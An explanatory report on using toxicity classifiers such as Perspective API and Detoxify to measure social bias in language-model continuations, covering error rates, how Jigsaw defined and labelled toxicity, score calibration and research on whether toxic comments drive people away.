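# Toxicity classifiers as a measure of social bias in text written by language models

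## Background: testing a language model for bias by scoring what it writes

A toxicity classifier is a program that rates how rude or abusive a text is, usually with a score from 0 to 1. Publishers and platforms use these classifiers to sort readers' comments. Researchers also use them to test language models for social bias. They have a model write about different groups of people, score the text with the classifier, and treat a difference between the groups' scores as a sign that the model is biased.

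### What the test looks for

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict how a passage continues. It gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. The opening that a person supplies is called the prompt, and the text the model adds is called the continuation.

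A language model usually picks its words partly by chance, so the same prompt gives a different continuation each time, and a tester learns very little from just one. Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, drew twenty continuations from each prompt. Chatbots also need an instruction to continue a text, because their makers train them to answer messages instead. Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and four other models, and told each one to continue the given text naturally for two or three sentences.

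"Social bias" covers much more than this test can measure. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) defines it as "disparate treatment or outcomes between social groups" that arise from historical and structural inequalities of power. A social group is any part of the population that shares an identity trait, such as religion, race or sexual orientation. Social bias therefore includes stereotypes, slurs, software that works badly for some dialects, and unfair decisions about jobs or loans. Scoring continuations only shows whether a model writes more negative or demeaning text about one group than about another. *BOLD* (Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021), a widely used collection of prompts, calls a model biased in roughly this sense.

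Bias in this sense is always a comparison. One vicious sentence about Muslims doesn't establish it, because the same model might write equally vicious sentences about everybody. *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (2022) notes that a good classifier can detect toxicity in a single sentence, while social bias becomes visible only across many generated texts. The large benchmark *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) makes the same distinction. It measures bias by counting words (for example, how often a model mentions men or women, and which occupations appear near them) and reports toxicity separately. The method described here uses toxicity to measure bias, by averaging the toxicity scores of many texts about each group and treating the difference between the averages as bias.

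### One measurement from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model writes worse things about Muslims than about Christians. She writes two prompts that differ in one word: "My new neighbour is a Muslim and everyone on the street says he" and "My new neighbour is a Christian and everyone on the street says he". *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a tester can isolate the effect of the identity named because the rest of the wording is the same. Other prompt sets give up some of that control by taking their openings from real text, as BOLD does with Wikipedia.

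The tester has the model continue each prompt 1,000 times. Some continuations are pleasant, such as "he has already mended two fences", and others are unpleasant, such as "he is a filthy liar". The classifier scores each one for toxicity, perhaps giving 0.02 to the first example and 0.91 to the second.

Next she sets a threshold of 0.5. Any text that scores at or above it counts as toxic, and the classifier is said to "flag" it. The classifier flags 59 of the 1,000 continuations about the Muslim neighbour (5.9%) and 30 of the 1,000 about the Christian one (3.0%). The group gap is 2.9 percentage points. The ratio is close to 2, so the researcher reports that the model writes toxic text about Muslims about twice as often as about Christians.

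Studies follow this outline with small variations. Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026), in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, used Detoxify, an open classifier that scores a text for toxicity, insult, threat and several related categories. They counted a text as toxic if its highest score in any category exceeded 0.5, then subtracted one group's share of toxic texts from the other's. Akyürek and colleagues used no threshold and instead divided the mean score of one group's texts by the mean score of the other's, so a result of 1 meant no difference. *ROBBIE* (2023) is a suite of bias tests that follow the same procedure, each consisting of a set of prompts and a classifier to score the continuations. Gallegos and colleagues call prompting, continuing and then evaluating the "standard approach" to judging bias from what a model writes.

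### How often the classifier is wrong

The classifier flagged 59 continuations, and some of those flags will be mistakes. To find out how many, we need to compare the flags with human judgement. Suppose a panel reads all 1,000 continuations about the Muslim neighbour and sorts them by hand, with the following result.

| | Classifier flags the text | Classifier does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
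| Human raters call it toxic | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Human raters call it not toxic | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Three quantities from this table are central to most of the debate about the method. The base rate is the share of texts that human raters would call toxic, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of those toxic texts that the classifier flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-toxic texts that it flags, here 19 out of 950, or 2%.

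Because so many of the texts are non-toxic, an FPR of only 2% produces 19 of the 59 flags, nearly a third. The measured share (5.9%) is fairly close to the base rate (5%) only because the 10 toxic texts that the classifier missed partly offset the 19 that it flagged wrongly. A researcher who relies on the classifier alone sees only the bottom row.

The rates in the invented table are optimistic. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of online communities around a genre of romance video games, tested several classifiers on labelled posts. One was Perspective API (Perspective), the free classifier run by Google's unit Jigsaw. Its TPR, called recall in the study, was 0.58 on the Chinese network Weibo and only 0.39 on Reddit. Yet its accuracy, the share of all posts it sorted correctly, was 0.85 on Weibo and 0.93 on Reddit. OpenAI's moderation tool had an accuracy of 0.95 on Reddit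 but caught only 6% of the toxic posts. Accuracy on Reddit was high because the base rate was low. The study's figures imply that only about 4% of the posts there were toxic, so a program that never flagged anything would have had an accuracy of about 0.96, higher than either classifier's. Accuracy is close to useless for judging a classifier when toxic text is rare, as it usually is in what current language models write.

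*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* includes, perhaps by accident, what looks like a false positive. To show how the benchmark calculates a toxicity rate, its documentation prints three prompts with their continuations and marks one continuation as toxic according to Perspective, for a rate of one in three. That continuation follows the start of a sentence about the father of Caspar Weinberger, the American politician, and describes him as the "son of an immigrant grocer". The example may be only schematic, but it's hard to see what a human rater would object to.

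### Why the method spread

The most obvious reason to use a classifier is that it can score far more text than people could practically read. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) collected ten continuations of each of BOLD's 23,679 prompts from each of eleven models, about 2.6 million texts in all. A person who judged one every ten seconds would need about 7,200 hours, or more than three years of full-time work, and a careful study would have several people judge each text.

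The method also works on free text, which is what people mostly get from these systems. Many other bias tests use multiple-choice questions or compare the probabilities that a model assigns to two prepared sentences. Testers often can't get those probabilities when a company offers its model only as an online service. Tests on generated text need only the output, so they remain possible in that case, as Gallegos and colleagues point out.

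Perspective became the standard tool for the scoring step. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. Perspective closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

Researchers probably chose Perspective more for practical reasons than for its accuracy. Hartmann and colleagues note that it was free, responded in about a tenth of a second, accepted a sentence without any preparation, returned one easily read number, and was backed by Google. Once major benchmarks had adopted it, anyone who wanted comparable results had a reason to use it too.

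Researchers' own explanations fit this account fairly well. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) cites Perspective's range of categories, its credibility in academic research and its consistent scoring of large datasets, but also acknowledges studies that found it biased across languages and contexts. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* used Perspective, even though newer classifiers may well have been better, because other researchers had examined it at length and its faults were well known, while those of the newer classifiers were not. That choice is sensible, provided that people who use the scores keep Perspective's faults in mind.

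### Two things that have to be true

A difference in toxicity scores between groups shows social bias in the language model only if toxicity is the right quantity to measure and the classifier measures it equally well for every group.

Papers often give only a brief argument for using toxicity to measure bias. *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models* (2023) is more open than most about the premise that a high toxicity score for a text that mentions a particular group can indicate bias against that group. "Can" is the right word because Jigsaw had comment sections in mind and defined toxicity by whether a remark is likely to make people leave a discussion. That definition may not also identify text that demeans a group.

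Recent results give some reason to doubt that toxicity scores are a good measure of bias. Across the six models that Bhargava and colleagues tested, the largest difference between any two groups in mean toxicity was 0.0019 on a scale from 0 to 1. The differences were far larger when the same continuations were scored for sentiment, meaning how positive or negative a text sounds. For Claude Opus 4.6, the most and least favourably treated religious outlooks were 0.278 apart in sentiment and 0.0001 apart in toxicity. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, and a difference in sentiment can come from the subject matter of the prompts without any prejudice in the model. Still, a toxicity gap near zero could mean either that the model treats the groups alike or that it so seldom writes anything abusive that a toxicity classifier has almost nothing to compare.

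The other requirement matters most when a gap does appear. Weeber and colleagues tested eleven openly available models from the Mistral, Llama and Qwen families and found more toxic continuations for African Americans than for European Americans. The difference was statistically significant in nine of the models, and it was generally weaker in those with instruction tuning, which is extra training to follow requests. (They also report a gap between Islam and Christianity, but it isn't significant in any of the eleven models.) The pattern for African Americans could well come from the models, but it could also arise because the classifier is more likely to flag harmless sentences about African Americans. A significance test can't distinguish between these explanations, because a classifier that makes the same mistake every time also produces a consistent difference. Gallegos and colleagues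 warn that a biased classifier can make the whole measurement unreliable.

Researchers can check for this problem by comparing TPR and FPR across groups, since a classifier that works equally well for two groups should have the same TPR and the same FPR for both. Tenorio and colleagues use this kind of measure elsewhere in their study to judge a language model's predictions about people's income and their risk of reoffending. They calculate the difference in TPR between white and Black people and the difference in FPR, and report whichever is larger. The same calculation could be run on a toxicity classifier, but it would require human labels for many texts about each group, and researchers use a classifier largely to avoid that labelling.

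## How toxicity is defined, labelled and turned into a score

Jigsaw wrote its definition of toxicity for comment sections, where the worry is that abuse drives people out. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the project to a meeting between Jigsaw's Conversation AI group and women who had been targeted in Gamergate, a harassment campaign that began around video games. The group concluded that abuse makes people stop expressing themselves or give up on a conversation. It also cited a survey in which 27% of American internet users had decided against posting something after seeing someone else harassed. It therefore made sense to define a bad comment by its effect on who stays in the discussion.

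Jigsaw trained its early classifiers on Wikipedia talk pages, where editors argue about changes to articles. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) used 127,820 talk-page comments that human raters had labelled toxic or non-toxic. Under the disengagement definition it used, a toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also "likely to make you leave a discussion". The raters labelled 9.6% of the comments in the general test set toxic.

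Perspective brought the same definition to publishers. Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, describes news sites that had closed their comment sections because sorting the comments took too much money and time. The wording changed slightly, from "make you leave" in Dixon and colleagues to "make someone leave" in Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*. A rater who reads "you" reports her own reaction, while one who reads "someone" has to predict other people's, so a thick-skinned rater could reasonably give opposite answers to the two questions.

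Jigsaw chose the word "toxic" because its raters disagreed less about it than about the other terms it tried for problematic comments, according to Blumer and Kleinberg (2024) in *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes*. Hate speech is a narrower category. Hartmann and colleagues describe it as speech aimed at people because of a protected characteristic, such as religion or race, whereas toxicity covers rudeness in general. Toxicity's breadth helps a moderator who wants to keep a discussion going, but it is much less obviously useful to a researcher looking for social bias. Blumer and Kleinberg mention critics who find the term too vague to mean anything, or who think people use it to avoid talking about identity-based hatred.

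Later studies give some reason to doubt that people easily agree on what is "toxic". Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, had separate pools of raters judge the same 25,500 comments. The average toxicity ratings of the African American pool and the control pool differed by at least a full point on 12.4% of the comments. For threats and profanity, the share was below 1%, but toxicity was rated on a longer scale, which makes large differences more likely.

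In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* (2020), Vidgen, Staton and colleagues asked five experienced annotators to apply Jigsaw's definition of toxicity to 1,000 tweets sent to British election candidates. One annotator labelled 12 tweets as toxic and another labelled 103. Agreement among the five was 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five other annotators, who judged a different sample for hate speech, reached 0.46. Both comparisons are imperfect, but they don't suggest that people apply "toxic" in much the same way.

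### From ratings to a label

Rieder and Skop describe how Jigsaw collected its labels. At least ten paid workers on the website Crowdflower rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", and Jigsaw then merged their ratings into a single label. Workers had to pass a test before they could start, and their instructions included eight examples.

Goyal and colleagues used the same kind of scale, scoring "very toxic" as −2, "toxic" as −1, "unsure" as 0 and "not toxic" as 1. They counted a comment as toxic if its average rating was below zero. For example, ten people might rate the comment "Only an idiot would move this article", with four choosing "not toxic", one "unsure", three "toxic" and two "very toxic". Their ratings would add up to −3, an average of −0.3, so the comment would count as toxic. A majority vote, which Vidgen and colleagues used for their tweets,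 would make it non-toxic, because only five of the ten people chose "toxic" or "very toxic".

A single label doesn't show how divided the raters were, however Jigsaw merges their votes. The comment about the idiot gets the same label as one that all ten raters found vile. Hartmann and colleagues also criticise Jigsaw for leaving much of the process undocumented, including who the raters were.

### "And" in the definition, "or" in the instructions

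Under the public definition, a toxic comment must be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and must also be likely to make someone leave. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions to raters required only one of these two conditions. The published instructions that Rieder and Skop quote support this, since the three adjectives are followed by "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". The word "somewhat" also makes the second condition easier to meet. The definition of severe toxicity that Blumer and Kleinberg quote also contains "or otherwise".

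The difference affects two kinds of comment. In this table, "civil" means neither rude, disrespectful nor unreasonable.

| Comment | Public definition | Published instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Rude, and likely to drive someone away | Toxic | Toxic |
| Rude, but unlikely to drive anyone away | Not toxic | Toxic |
| Civil, but likely to drive someone away | Not toxic | Toxic |
| Civil, and unlikely to drive anyone away | Not toxic | Not toxic |

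Friendly swearing belongs in the second row. The third row matters more for social bias. It might include a calm remark that people of the reader's religion would be happier in another country, unless the rater already considered that disrespectful. The looser instructions at least let raters count polite prejudice as toxic, but only if they noticed it.

The mismatch may not affect all of Jigsaw's data. Vasserman's slide presentation on Jigsaw's work, *Conversation—AI*, shows the question used for a later collection of about two million comments from Civil Comments, a defunct commenting platform for news sites. Its wording is "that is likely to make you leave", so a comment has to meet both conditions. Goyal and colleagues report nearly the same wording for their own raters. But the research group's website, Conversation AI, describes the score as similarity to comments that people have called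 "toxic" or likely to make them leave, which again requires only one of the two. Hartmann and colleagues are right about the published instructions, but Jigsaw seems to have used both versions. The difference may have little practical effect, since paid raters probably go by tone and don't analyse the grammar.

### The other attributes

Jigsaw also asked raters about more specific features of each comment and trained Perspective to give a separate score for each feature, which Jigsaw calls an attribute. The main attributes besides toxicity are as follows.

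| Attribute | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Severe toxicity | Comments of the kind that raters called "very toxic" |
| Identity attack | Negative or hateful comments that target someone for their identity |
| Insult | Insulting, inflammatory or negative comments about a person or group |
| Profanity | Swearing and other obscene language |
| Threat | An intention to hurt a person or group |

The severe toxicity score uses the same ratings as the toxicity score but focuses on the worst end of the scale. According to the documentation of the *perspective package*, used to access Perspective from the programming language R, this makes the score much less sensitive to swearing in a positive comment.

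Of Jigsaw's attributes, identity attack is the closest to social bias, and a researcher could build a bias test on it. However, Hartmann and colleagues observe that later research usually keeps only the general toxicity score. They also criticise Jigsaw for defining each attribute in one sentence without explaining how the attributes relate to one another or to toxicity. For instance, an insult can be a negative comment about a group, so "Muslims are a stain on this town" is both an insult and an identity attack.

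One of Vasserman's slides scores the comment "Shut up. You're an idiot!" at 0.9 for toxicity but only 0.4 for insult. The comment also gets 0.4 for profanity, although it contains no swear word. The numbers may be only illustrative, but if they're real, it's hard to see what the insult score measures.

Perspective also offered experimental attributes based on a different source, 16 million comments that the *New York Times* had already moderated and gave to Jigsaw. Rieder and Skop list "inflammatory", "unsubstantial" and "likely to reject" among them. These attributes are based on one newspaper's decisions about what to publish, so they reflect its editorial preferences as well as abuse.

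### What a score of 0.8 means

Training uses the labelled comments to produce a classifier that can score new text. The classifier scores each labelled comment, and the training process adjusts it to bring its scores closer to the labels. Early versions used the words in a comment but ignored their order. Later ones represented each word as a long list of numbers that captured something of its meaning, and passed these lists to a neural network. Rieder and Skop describe the result as a statistical association, in which certain words or combinations of words raise the score. A harmless identity term can come to raise the score in the same way.

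This training data records raters' guesses about how likely a comment is to make someone leave a discussion, not whether anyone left. The classifier learns which texts resemble those that raters called toxic, so its scores don't show whether toxic comments actually drive people away.

Rieder and Skop stress that the score expresses how likely a reader is to see a comment as toxic. It doesn't measure severity. A classifier could therefore give 0.95 to "you're a bloody idiot" and 0.6 to a carefully worded argument for expelling a minority, because the insult looks more like the comments that raters labelled toxic, even though most people would find the argument far worse.

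Jigsaw adjusts Perspective's scores, so a score need not equal the share of readers who would find a text toxic. According to Perspective's documentation, as quoted in a user's question to Unitary, the maker of Detoxify, a score of 0.8 means that "8 out of 10 people would perceive that comment as toxic". Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalised the scores, meaning that it adjusted them to a common scale, using a set of texts of which half were toxic. Vidgen and colleagues add that Jigsaw did this by fitting a curve that never falls as the original score rises. They understand the main purpose to be keeping 0.8 a useful threshold for moderators when Jigsaw updates the classifier.

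If the adjustment works perfectly, 80 of every 100 texts that score 0.8 in an evenly split collection are toxic. Ordinary collections contain far less toxic text than that. Suppose that the toxic texts in a new collection resemble those in Jigsaw's set, that the non-toxic ones do too, and that only the proportions differ. If *s* is the score and *b* is the base rate in the new collection, the chance that a text with that score is toxic is

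*s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *b*)).

With a base rate of 5%, a score of 0.8 gives a probability of toxicity of 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19), or about 17%. With a base rate of 1%, the same score gives about 4%.

When *s* is 0.5, a common threshold, the formula reduces to *b*, so a text with that score is no more likely to be toxic than one picked at random from the collection. Flagged texts as a whole are more likely to be toxic than those at the threshold, because many of them score well above it. At a base rate of 5%, a text needs a score of 0.95 before it is as likely to be toxic as not. Real classifiers won't follow the formula exactly, but it shows that a score is hard to interpret without the base rate.

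Vidgen and colleagues found a gap of about this size in their election tweets. A tweet that scored about 0.7 on Perspective had about a 0.2 probability of being judged toxic by a majority of the five annotators. The formula gives the same probability if the base rate is about 10%, though the annotators may also have been less likely than Jigsaw's raters to call something toxic.

Perspective was much better at ranking the tweets. Given one toxic and one non-toxic tweet from the sample, it scored the toxic one higher about 90% of the time. Vidgen and colleagues conclude that a higher score means a higher chance of abuse, but that a score twice as high doesn't mean abuse is twice as likely or twice as strong. This complicates bias studies that divide one group's mean score by another's, since a ratio of 2 doesn't show that a model's texts about the first group are twice as toxic.

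Researchers can correct the scores for their own material if they have human labels for some of it. Vidgen and colleagues fitted a new curve to 80% of their labelled tweets and tested it on the rest. The average squared difference between the score and the human label (1 for toxic, 0 for non-toxic) fell from 0.25 to 0.06.

Even a corrected score depends on whose judgments went into it, so saying that eight out of ten people would call a text toxic means little without specifying which people. *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives* found that tuning classifiers such as Perspective to individual people could improve their accuracy by 86% on average.

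### Scoring each text without its context

Jigsaw's raters saw each comment without the conversation around it, and Perspective also scores text without that context. As Hartmann and colleagues point out, the same words therefore get the same score no matter who is speaking to whom. For example, an insult between old friends gets the same score as the same insult from a stranger.

*A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* found that people judged more of its samples toxic when they were given context. Labels collected without context may therefore miss some toxicity, although context can also make an offensive-sounding sentence harmless.

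The prompt is the most important context for a language model's continuation. If the prompt mentions a Muslim neighbour and a tester submits only the continuation, "he is a filthy liar", the classifier cannot connect the insult with the neighbour. Submitting the prompt as well fixes this, but adds an identity term that may change the score by itself. Dhamala and colleagues tried to avoid that problem in BOLD by replacing religions, professions and political ideologies in the prompts with "XYZ", and people's names with "Person", when they calculated their measures. As a result, the classifier can receive an attack on Islam as an attack on "XYZ".

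Perspective also missed context in longer texts because it scored only the first 501 characters, according to Hartmann and colleagues, which is usually two or three sentences. Abuse later in a story would have no effect on the score. The published documentation didn't mention this limit.

A more basic difficulty is that the disengagement definition is about whether a comment would drive people out of a discussion. When a language model continues a sentence about a neighbour, there is no discussion to leave. The classifier still returns a score, because it can score any text whose words resemble those in its training data.

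### The same labels under other definitions

Some researchers avoid the difficulty by using a definition that doesn't depend on whether a text is likely to make someone leave a discussion. In BOLD, Dhamala and colleagues call a text toxic if its language is "disrespectful, abusive, unpleasant, and/or harmful". This definition is much looser, since even a factual account of a famine is unpleasant to read.

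BOLD's toxicity classifier is a version of BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt for classifying text. It was trained further on data from a public competition run by Jigsaw. According to TensorFlow's *wikipedia toxicity subtypes*, that data consists of Wikipedia talk-page comments that Jigsaw annotated. The labels the classifier learned from were therefore not based on BOLD's definition of toxicity. Bad medical advice, for example, is harmful, but a classifier trained to recognise rude comments is unlikely to flag it.

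In BOLD, Dhamala and colleagues counted a text as toxic if any of six labels applied, including threat, insult and obscenity. They also collected new human ratings to check their measures, so the scores don't depend on Jigsaw's labels alone. Still, BOLD's broader definition is unlikely to explain a disagreement between its classifier and Perspective about a text.

Unitary trained Detoxify on data from three Jigsaw competitions, and Hartmann and colleagues conclude that it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. The data includes comments from Wikipedia and Civil Comments, so Detoxify may have inherited both the "or" and the "and". According to its documentation, it tends to score swearing as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

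A score of 0.7 from Detoxify could correspond to quite a different score from Perspective, because Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores after training, and training another classifier on the same comments doesn't reproduce that adjustment. A reply on Unitary's page nevertheless describes Detoxify's scores as probabilities similar to Perspective's and suggests 0.7 as a starting threshold.

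## Whether toxic content drives people away, and which people

The disengagement definition includes the prediction that a toxic comment is likely to make people leave a discussion. Jigsaw's raters could only guess at this. Other researchers have studied what people did around toxic comments, and their results seem to conflict. Much of the conflict disappears once we separate three claims: that a toxic comment drives away the person it attacks, that it drives away other people who read it, and that it lowers the total amount of activity.

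### The person attacked

The best evidence for the definition comes from Wikipedia. Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier (2023), in *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, analysed 57 million comments in six languages from user talk pages, where editors write to one another directly. For each editor who had received a toxic comment, they counted the days with at least one edit in the 100 days before the comment and in the 100 days after it. To allow for any ordinary decline, they made the same count for similarly active editors who had received a non-toxic comment, and subtracted one change from the other:

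Δ = (days after toxic − days before toxic) − (days after non-toxic − days before non-toxic).

On English Wikipedia, a toxic comment was associated with about 1.2 fewer active days over the next 100 days (Δ = −1.2). In the other five languages, Δ ranged from −0.3 (Italian) to −1.9 (French).

The loss of 1.2 days is an average over many editors who carried on as before and some who stopped for good. Both new editors and those who had made dozens of edits were more likely to leave Wikipedia after an edit that drew a toxic comment than after other edits. Newcomers who received a toxic comment after their first or second edit were 1.8 times less likely to continue than those who didn't.

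These figures don't prove that the comments caused the departures. An editor whose work others keep removing is more likely to be insulted and also has another reason to quit. Smirnov and colleagues accept that a wider conflict may explain part of what they found, though the title of an earlier version, *Toxic comments reduce the activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, made a stronger causal claim. They also cite a 2015 survey of 3,845 Wikipedia editors, in which 20% of those who had witnessed harassment said they had stopped contributing for a while. The survey was voluntary, so its percentages may not hold for editors in general, but it suggests that harassment by itself makes some people stop.

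### Other readers

Experiments are better at showing cause and effect, and the most direct one points to the opposite conclusion. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter adverts, to install a browser extension. The extension recorded what people did for two weeks. For the next six weeks, it hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from about half of them without notifying them, which removed about 7% of what the three sites would have shown.

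People who no longer saw toxic comments spent less time on these sites, which is the opposite of what we would expect if such comments put readers off. Their time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or about 9%, and their time on YouTube fell by 0.6 minutes. The change on Twitter was too small to distinguish from chance. An index combining time spent, content viewed, advert clicks and other activity fell by 0.054 standard deviations across the three sites.

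The effect is small, and the evidence for it isn't overwhelming. The fall in the index is significant only at the 10% level under a stricter calculation that treats each person's days as related. People also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other websites where the extension hid nothing, mainly other social media such as Reddit. This offsets most of the roughly 2.3 minutes they lost on the three filtered sites, so they may have switched sites more than they cut down.

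A separate survey experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, with 4,120 people, suggests a reason. People who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to click through to the comments, apparently out of curiosity. But the experiment also found some evidence that people wanted more money to read further posts like the hateful one they had seen. People can read all of a toxic argument even if they dislike it, so time spent is a poor guide to whether they mind it.

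A much larger experiment found almost no effect in either direction. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours who join under their real names. In the stronger trial, filtering newsfeeds cut views of offensive posts by 95% for 50,000 people, while another 50,000 had unfiltered feeds. Over the next 60 days, the two groups didn't differ significantly in how often they visited or how much they wrote. The trial was large enough to detect an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, less than half the effect in the browser experiment.

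One possible explanation is that Nextdoor has too little offensive content for its removal to matter. In the weaker trial, people in the unfiltered group each viewed about 360 comments in a month, only about two of which other members had reported as hurtful or harmful.

A reader's political side also matters. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks and analysed survey answers from 664 people. Those who had toxic content hidden reported more symptoms of anxiety and depression (0.15 standard deviations) and more loneliness (0.34). Hiding posts at random had no such effect on symptoms. The experiment, which Jigsaw partly funded, didn't examine engagement. But where the researchers could identify the politics of a hidden toxic post, it usually matched the reader's own.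 An insult aimed at the other party doesn't attack the reader, and may even help the reader feel less lonely.

Some people who witness abuse seem to withdraw. *The Chilling* (2025), a study of online attacks on journalists, found that the journalists' supporters replied only in the early stages of a conversation, while attackers and bystanders became more toxic as it went deeper. The researchers' conclusion that the hostility discouraged supporters from taking part is plausible, but supporters may have wanted only to answer the journalist and had no reason to argue with strangers further down.

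Removing toxic content can drive people away too. *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) reports that 15.6% of the users involved left Reddit after it banned about 2,000 communities. These users had lost entire communities, not only the toxic comments in them. Blumer and Kleinberg found that the most active users are the most toxic on Reddit, while the least active are the most toxic on Wikipedia. A measure that repels toxic people would therefore probably reduce activity more on Reddit than on Wikipedia.

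### Total activity

Saveski, Roy and Roy (2021), in *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter*, collected 1.18 million Twitter conversations that began with tweets by or mentioning major news outlets and candidates in the 2018 American elections. They represented each conversation as a reply tree, in which each reply is linked to the tweet it answers. Conversations with more participants and those with larger, wider and deeper trees had a higher share of toxic tweets. In the news conversations, 30% of replies to toxic tweets were toxic, compared with 18% of replies to non-toxic tweets.

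This is hard to reconcile with the idea that toxic tweets usually end conversations. But it does not show that toxicity makes a conversation grow, since a divisive subject could attract both more people and more abuse.

A smaller study, *User Engagement and the Toxicity of Tweets* (2022), compares about 85,300 Twitter conversations and finds that toxic ones are longer but involve fewer people. The difference in length isn't surprising, because the study counts a conversation as toxic if it contains even one toxic tweet, and longer conversations have more chances to contain one. The smaller number of people is consistent with a few people arguing at length while others stay out.

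Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, tested the definition more directly, with about 500 million comments from eight platforms. They divided long threads into equal segments and calculated participation in each segment as the number of different commenters divided by the number of comments. Participation fell as threads went on, at about the same rate in toxic threads as in others, while toxicity stayed roughly level. Avalle and colleagues conclude that toxicity doesn't generally make people leave, contrary to Perspective's definition. They acknowledge that they couldn't observe people who only read, some of whom may have stayed out because of the toxicity.

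People often cite Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, as evidence that hostility attracts an audience. They analysed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. Each additional word that referred to political opponents, such as a politician's name or "leftist", went with about 67% more shares. Words for the poster's own side made no clear difference. (The pattern isn't fixed. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* reports that expressions of solidarity became more important after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in 2024.)

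However, a post can name an opponent without being toxic. One of the most widely shared posts simply announced that Trump had been impeached. Each word naming an opponent went with about twice as many "angry" reactions, so hostility probably plays some part in the sharing. But Rathje and colleagues couldn't tell who was sharing the posts, and share counts leave out people who saw a post and left.

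### How all of these findings can be true

Suppose ten people have each written two comments in a thread, and the last comment insults one of them. She leaves, and so do two others who find the insult unpleasant. The remaining seven each write two more comments, and five newcomers attracted by the argument write two each.

| | Before the insult | After the insult |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 20 | 24 |
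| People commenting | 10 | 12 |
| Participation (people divided by comments) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Original members still present | 10 | 7 |

The insult drove away its target and two bystanders, but the thread became busier and participation didn't change. Researchers who count comments would conclude that toxicity attracts people, while those who calculate participation would conclude that it makes no difference. To detect that three people left, a study would have to follow individuals, as Smirnov and colleagues did.

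There is fairly good evidence that toxic content drives away the people it targets, but the evidence for other readers is mixed. There is little sign that toxicity lowers total activity. The studies identified toxic or hostile text in different ways.

| Study | What counted as toxic or hostile |
|---|---|
| Smirnov and colleagues | 0.8 or more on any of six Perspective attributes |
| Avalle and colleagues | More than 0.6 on Perspective |
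| Saveski and colleagues | More than 0.531 on Perspective |
| Grüning and Katsaros, stronger trial | 0.70 or more on Perspective |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, engagement experiment | More than 0.3 on Detoxify, for text in English |
| Rathje and colleagues | Words for political opponents, with no toxicity classifier |

Perspective is a reasonable choice for testing whether its scores match its own definition of toxicity. If high-scoring comments don't drive people away, the scores don't measure what the definition describes. Perspective is less suitable for finding out whether toxic comments in general drive people away, because it misclassifies some of them.

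Random errors of this kind usually make a real difference look smaller. Smirnov and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation, so the true loss of activity among Wikipedia editors may be larger than they estimated. Avalle and colleagues found no effect in their data, but for the same reason, that result is less convincing than the number of comments suggests.

Classifier errors that depend on a thread's topic can have the opposite effect. A thread about a war may score highly because of its violent vocabulary, and may also be long because people disagree about the war. Toxicity scores and length would then rise together even if nobody was rude. Smirnov and colleagues mention this danger for pages where editors discuss articles, which is one reason to use personal talk pages instead. Avalle and colleagues got similar results with other classifiers, but those could easily share this weakness.

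### Whose departure counts

The definition doesn't specify who has to leave, which matters a lot for small groups. Suppose 1,000 people, 20 of them Muslim, read a remark about Muslims, and it drives away 12 of the 20 and nobody else. The remark seems unlikely to make people leave, because only 1.2% of the readers left, but most of the Muslims are gone. Raters could easily miss this, because ten raters picked at random from the same population would have about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of including no Muslims.

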